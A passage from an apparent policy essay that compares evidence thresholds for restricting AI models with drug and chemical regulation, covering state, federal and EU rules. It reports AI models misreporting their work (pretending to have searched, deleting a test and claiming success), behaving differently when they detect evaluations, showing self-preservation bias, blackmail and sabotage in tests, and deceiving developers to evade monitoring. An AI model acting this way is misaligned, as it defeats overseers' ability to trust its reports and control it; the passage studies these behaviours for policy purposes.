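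The decision rule used earlier for a drug shows that a low cost does not by itself justify a process rule. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that the hazard is real, a million uses before better data arrive and €1 million of harm per event. A ban that costs €500 million and prevents 80% of the harm is worthwhile if the harm occurs in more than about 1 in 480 uses. A reporting rule that costs €1 million and prevents 1% of the harm is worthwhile above about 1 in 3,000. But if the reporting rule prevents only 0.1% of the harm, the threshold rises to 1 in 300, which is higher than the ban's. The value of a process rule therefore depends on someone using the information it produces.

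Some of the information may also be hard to produce. The most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework include evaluations of severe risks and independent audits, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these rely on methods that do not yet exist. Auditors may have to start before the methods are ready, since the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A compulsory audit with no agreed method might create false confidence, although auditors could develop better methods by doing the work.

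Newsom asked a group of academics for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy" without endorsing any particular bill. They define evidence broadly to include harm that has already happened, modelling, historical comparisons and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a system fail. By this definition, a test that provokes sabotage can justify a policy response even if no customer has reported any.

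They also recommend a system for reporting adverse events, much like those for medicines, as well as whistleblower protections and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Existing agencies could use the reports to act under laws they already enforce, and legislators could use them to find gaps. In *Science* in 2025, many of the same researchers, including most of those who wrote the 2024 statement, argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Casper and colleagues therefore disagree with these researchers mainly about how firmly governments should require the evidence, and how much of it they need before imposing a costly restriction.

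The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would enforce a process rule with a ban, since developers could not release a model without taking part in testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to join an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy, and any company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the department would then have to use the results, including any evidence of scheming, when recommending standards and possible licensing rules to Congress.

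### Preparing to restrict later

Process rules do not restrict a dangerous model, so on their own they are milder than suspending a medicine. Governments and companies have also considered how to prepare for a restriction they may need later.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate well if they have to. The argument starts from five assumptions:

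- AI that transforms society might plausibly arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible rules.
- Nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some regulation, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Capable regulators take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may be too late.

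Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, sharing findings with allies and building the capacity to test models before release. They also want legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They say these measures would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies. Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach with heavy restrictions that last until developers prove their systems safe.

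The fifth assumption is persuasive even to someone who expects no catastrophe, because an agency cannot hire evaluators, gain secure access to models and write emergency procedures in the week after an incident. The second assumption is more contentious, because people who think the risks exceed the benefits will not be satisfied with preparation. Winter and Bullock also argue that almost anything that slightly improves society's chances would be worthwhile. A supporter of a pause could use the same argument to defend restrictions that the two reject.

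Developers have tried to decide in advance when to act by making if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon, the company will pause until certain safeguards are in place. The trigger is normally a capability that researchers can test for, so the company does not need to know how often customers would misuse the model or how often the model would misbehave.

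Anthropic adopted commitments of this kind in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Nobody outside a company can enforce a voluntary commitment, so the company can withdraw it just when it becomes hard to keep. A company that pauses alone also loses customers and researchers to competitors, and if those competitors continue developing, the danger may hardly fall. A law that applies to every developer would remove much of this disadvantage, at least within one country.

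### When a government may stop a model

Several American proposals include an emergency power, which is closer to the suspension of a medicine. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors announced it in July, within days of the attack on Hugging Face. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the first version of that act, from the same week, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model even inside the company that made it. Jacobs says the power in the SAFE AI Act would apply when models pose a "serious and immediate danger".

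Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes a confidential draft that the company showed to legislators. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

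The draft sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. Officials could agree that a model has a 5% chance of escaping control and killing hundreds of people within two years, and still disagree about whether that risk is imminent. The officials who suspended phenformin as an imminent hazard had estimates of deaths among patients, but if a model has shown dangerous behaviour only in tests, a company could argue that no imminent risk had been shown.

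Under the draft, independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

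The US government has restricted models without publishing a clear standard of evidence. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of models before release and disclaimed any power to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls and the administration's other steps amount to licensing in practice.

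Members of both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked what "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, another copy of the release). In August five senators were still complaining that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

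The department may have had good evidence for the export controls that it could not publish, so the senators' complaint does not show that the controls were a mistake. But a company cannot supply the missing evidence if it does not know what the department needs to see. The European review of a suspended medicine is better in this respect, because outsiders can usually read the reasons for a restriction and know which committee will reconsider it.

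### What triggers a duty under existing laws

The laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed avoid most of these problems by relying mainly on process rules. The table shows when each law applies to a developer and some of what it then requires.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
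| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk** | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training; the Commission can also designate models | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |

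None of these triggers requires a known rate of misalignment in deployment, or even a demonstrated hazard in the particular model. A developer comes under the law because its model took a great deal of computing power to train or because the company is large. Legislators have treated size as a rough sign of possible danger, which Casper and colleagues consider acceptable for process rules.

Probability matters more once the rules apply to a developer. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, developers estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. They can use words or broad categories if they have no number. The European Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and can restrict or withdraw a model where necessary. It can use these powers without a measured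 misalignment rate.

California's law and Anthropic's draft bill both set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the threshold helps determine which dangers a company must plan for and report, so setting it high mainly limits paperwork. But under Anthropic's draft it would limit the government's power to stop a model, so a model that posed a serious but smaller danger could stay on the market.

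The incident triggers say more about how legislators view misalignment. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. theft of a model, or other unauthorized access to its internal parameters, that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred;
3. loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

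Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. A developer that provokes sabotage in a laboratory scenario therefore does not have to report it as an incident, although the result might affect its published risk assessments. The exclusion makes some sense, because companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every successful one to the authorities. But it also means that the law gives the least weight to evidence from these tests, which is usually the first to appear.

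The July version of the FRONTIER Act used similar categories but dropped most of the conditions about injury. The sponsor's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), lists unauthorized access to a model and loss of control as incidents in their own right. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

This difference could decide whether an event like the attack on Hugging Face has to be reported. Under the July bill, a loss of control would have to be reported even if nobody was injured. In California, a developer would have to report an event without injuries only if its agents had deceived it to get around its controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could dispute both points. A reporting rule for misaligned agents works better if it covers the loss of control itself,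 because officials can then learn from an incident before a similar one injures somebody.

State rules may not last. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would create federal requirements for frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could override several state laws, including the three for frontier developers. The newer bills from Schiff, Trahan and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Different definitions of an incident could then apply at once, so a developer might have to report an event in one state but not in another.

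## Where AI differs from chemicals and medicines

AI laws and bills borrow a good deal from the rules for chemicals and medicines. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which describes a workshop on medical AI, accepts the drug comparison as a guide to testing and follow-up but warns against extending it uncritically. Drugs usually have a stable composition, whereas AI systems change and depend on their surroundings. AI differs from chemicals and medicines in several other ways, which do not all favour the same position.

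### Models change faster than molecules

Phenformin has the same chemical structure today as in 1977, so doctors could still use the old estimates of its risk. AI developers replace their products much faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced those models on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. If researchers had taken six months from the June release to measure how often Fable 5 misbehaved, Anthropic would have replaced the model twice before they finished.

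The best evidence on how quickly rates go out of date comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools, in successive ChatGPT models. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The other nine changed less, so the old figures were still a fair guide to them. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI had adjusted the model's standing instructions.

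New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to allow for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Nobody could have predicted this from the rates of misbehaviour measured in earlier models.

Waiting for a measured risk may therefore produce the measurement too late to be useful. But hazard findings also go out of date. Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests, so a permanent ban based on the 2025 results would rest on evidence about models that their developers have since replaced. A short restriction, with a new measurement at each release, suits a changing product better.

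### Rates in weeks, if developers share their logs

Cancer risks take decades to measure mainly because the disease takes decades to appear, but a misaligned action usually leaves a trace in the record of the session. Suppose a service handles a million independent sessions a day and its developer can reliably check them all. By the rule of three, three days without a case would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in a million. A drug company would have to treat three million patients without a case to set the same limit on a side effect.

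Before releasing a model, developers can even estimate how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted the misbehaviour. After release, they checked the forecast by repeating the count on real conversations. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Drug companies cannot do this, because they cannot find out how past patients would have reacted to a new medicine.

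The method has already produced one large error. OpenAI's researchers forecast calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations but later found it in 35.2, mostly because the simulation did not match the real product closely enough. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The main forecasts left out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a misaligned model could do more damage than in a chat. Some harm will still be slow to appear. If an agent leaves a security hole in a program, nobody may notice until a criminal uses it.

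Even so, waiting is a much more reasonable policy for common AI misbehaviour than for carcinogens, provided that someone outside the company can find out how often the misbehaviour occurs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well outsiders could forecast these rates without OpenAI's private data. They ran the same simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were within about a factor of three on average. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

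Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have often chosen and paid their own outside auditors, and that auditors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Anyone who wants to wait for a measured risk therefore has good reason to support compulsory monitoring reports, because without them the risk may never be measured.

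### From tests to ordinary use

When toxicologists extrapolate from rats to people, they have to allow for differences in dose and biology. Extrapolating from AI safety tests to ordinary use is similar, but an AI model may also act differently if its instructions look like a test, whereas a rat's thyroid reacts to a dye in the same way whether or not the rat is in an experiment. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

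Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own sessions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the sessions from every group of standard tests. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

A model's replies do not always show that it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measure of internal activity separated test questions from real conversations better than chance in all six models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign of awareness. Differences in style between benchmark questions and chats may explain some of the separation, but an evaluator who reads only the replies could miss a good deal of awareness. Chow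 (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the ability is spreading, with Chinese models going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Recognizing a test distorts a measured rate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. Some evidence suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn, describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

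*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a test designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. If it holds up, a correction for this effect based on Fable 5.1 would have been far too small for Fable 5.2.

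Other results suggest that tests make models look more dangerous than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so some failures may come from misunderstanding the test.

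*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes another explanation, that models misbehave in tests because they conform to what researchers seem to expect. In its experiments, models trained to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test.

There is also evidence that evaluation awareness has only a small effect on how models behave. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that suppressing evaluation awareness in two models did not increase their measured self-preservation bias. Anthropic said in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that evaluation awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

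Published results do not always let readers correct for evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported internal signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment because the model referred so often to being in a test.

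AI regulators could add a safety margin to the rate of misaligned behavior measured in tests, as toxicologists do when they apply a factor of 100 to doses from animal studies, but they have little evidence about how large the margin should be.

This uncertainty weakens a hazard finding less than it weakens a measured rate, because a test that provokes sabotage still shows that the model is capable of it. A low rate of sabotage in tests is much weaker evidence that a model is safe to release. But acting only on hazards that appear in tests is also risky, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass them all.

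### What counts as a dose

A chemical's dose is the amount that reaches the body. AI has no single equivalent, but several things could serve a similar purpose.

| Possible measure | Example of a higher "dose" | What it mainly increases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | A billion sessions instead of a million | How many times something can go wrong |
| Length of each run | A week's work instead of one answer | Opportunities to misbehave within a session |
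| Permissions | Control of live servers instead of a test copy | Harm from each event |
| Capability | Skill at finding unknown software flaws | Harm from each event, and possibly the difficulty of detecting it |

The length of an AI's task matters because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it. The company then rebuilt the safeguards to monitor each whole run as well as individual actions.

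Capability is closer to potency than to dose, because it is a property of the model, not of how people use it. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because the risk doubles if a new model misbehaves a fifth as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time.

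Critics object that hazard-based rules ignore potency, so a potency scale for misaligned behaviour would help. An AI version of the T25, the dose that gives tumours to a quarter of animals, might be the task length at which a quarter of runs include a serious violation. A model that reached this point on one-hour tasks would be more dangerous than an equally capable one that reached it only on week-long tasks.

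Such a figure would be hard to reproduce because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, small differences in prompts can greatly change test results. Misbehaviour also need not rise steadily with exposure. Cheating in Vaid's networks disappeared when the agents moved on to a second problem.

Broad bands seem more realistic. An agency could rank behaviours by severity, from false progress reports to disabling oversight to attacks on outsiders, and allow fewer permissions to models that had shown the worse ones. It could do this before anyone knew how often the behaviours occurred, much as EU pesticide law can allow a carcinogen in a closed system that excludes human contact. People who dislike outright bans should find this easier to accept, since it limits exposure and leaves the product on sale.

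### A thousand failures at once

Drug reactions mostly affect patients independently. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, one patient's illness does not make the next patient's more likely. The main exception is a contaminated batch. Copies of an AI model resemble a single batch because they can fail together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that one malicious prompt or unfamiliar situation can cause every agent built on the same model to fail. Agents can also draw one another into misbehaviour, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

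Suppose one run in a million goes badly wrong, and people run a model a billion times. On average, there will be 1,000 bad runs. These might be separate failures that each do €1,000 of damage. But if agents work in groups of 1,000 and fail only as a whole group, the same rate means one episode on average. Suppose such a group can do €100 million of damage, for example by breaking into a bank.

| | Separate failures | Groups of 1,000 agents |
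|---|---|---|
| Expected bad runs in a billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected episodes | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of no bad run in the first 10 million | About 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Chance of no bad run in the whole billion | Practically zero | 37% |
| Expected damage | €1 million | €100 million |

If the failures are separate, a regulator who studies the first 10 million runs will probably find between 4 and 16 bad ones, enough for a rough estimate. If they come in groups, the regulator will almost certainly find none, although the expected damage is 100 times as great. The decision rule used earlier for a drug still works for groups if *r* is the rate of episodes per run and *h* is the damage from a whole episode.

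Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them reduces the danger less than it would if they failed independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of this correlation may have come from answers that were already in the training data.

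Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents running 23 models write 48 versions of a program from one specification. Many of the failures occurred in several versions.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that greater capability can make AI models more likely to fail together. Failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. In simulated financial markets with misleading information, these shared failures produced errors five to seven times as large as random noise alone did.

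These studies concern mistakes rather than misaligned aims, so they do not show that models from different companies would join the same attack. But they make it unsafe to assume that the models would fail independently. This is a serious problem for a policy of waiting, because the record may look clean until the first disaster. Limiting how many agents can work together would reduce the damage from one episode, even if nobody knew how often such episodes occur.

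### Recalling a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user almost at once. Drug regulators usually need longer. Doctors, for example, had 90 days to move patients off phenformin. The developer can also restore the model quickly if the alarm proves false, because it still has the files and the servers, whereas RotaShield never returned to the market.

Provisional restriction therefore suits a hosted model better than it suits most medicines. Still, a business that depends on the model may have to stop work, and withdrawing the model does not undo what it has already done, such as copying confidential files. In its August risk report, Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

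Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, the developer cannot repair them, and users can remove their safeguards by training the model further. A later ban would stop some people from using the model but leave the copies in place, much as bans on asbestos left it in buildings.

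A regulator who plans to restrict first and review later has to act before a model's weights are public, because publishing them is irreversible. This strengthens the case for acting on a hazard alone, at least until there is better evidence. One compromise would be for the developer to host the model for a few months, measure how it behaves in real use, and publish the weights only if the results are good enough.

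However, delaying the release of model weights hinders safety research. Heidari and colleagues could examine the internal activity of the six models they studied because the developers had published the weights. Downloaded copies also stay the same unless someone alters them, so a rate measured on them stays valid longer than one measured on a hosted model that its developer keeps changing.

### What a restriction gives up

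Most phenformin users could take another treatment, and confectioners can use dyes other than Red No. 3, but a general restriction on AI would affect many unrelated uses at once. Anthropic's announcement of version 5.2 lists software migrations, electronic design, black-hole physics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Suppose a model has ten uses, each worth €50 million, and is expected to do €60 million of harm, 90% of it through one use. Blocking that use is worthwhile, because it costs €50 million and prevents €54 million of harm. Blocking all ten costs €500 million and prevents only €60 million of harm. Broad bans are therefore much harder to justify than removing a dye, unless the possible harm is enormous or irreversible.

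A narrow restriction on AI can leave users with a substitute. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests were harmless. Most people could therefore keep using Fable 5 for nearly everything.

An older model is not always safer, though. In the system card for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, Anthropic described its behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Switching to Opus 4.8 would reduce what a misaligned model could do, but might not make misbehaviour much rarer. Manufacturers had a similar problem when they replaced BPA with bisphenol S.

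The safeguard on Fable 5 works because a filter can recognize a question about hacking. Misaligned behaviour can occur in any subject. For example, an agent given a harmless-looking request to convert some software tests might delete one and report success. A narrow restriction on misalignment would therefore have to limit what agents may do rather than which topics they may discuss, for example by requiring a person's approval before they change a live system.
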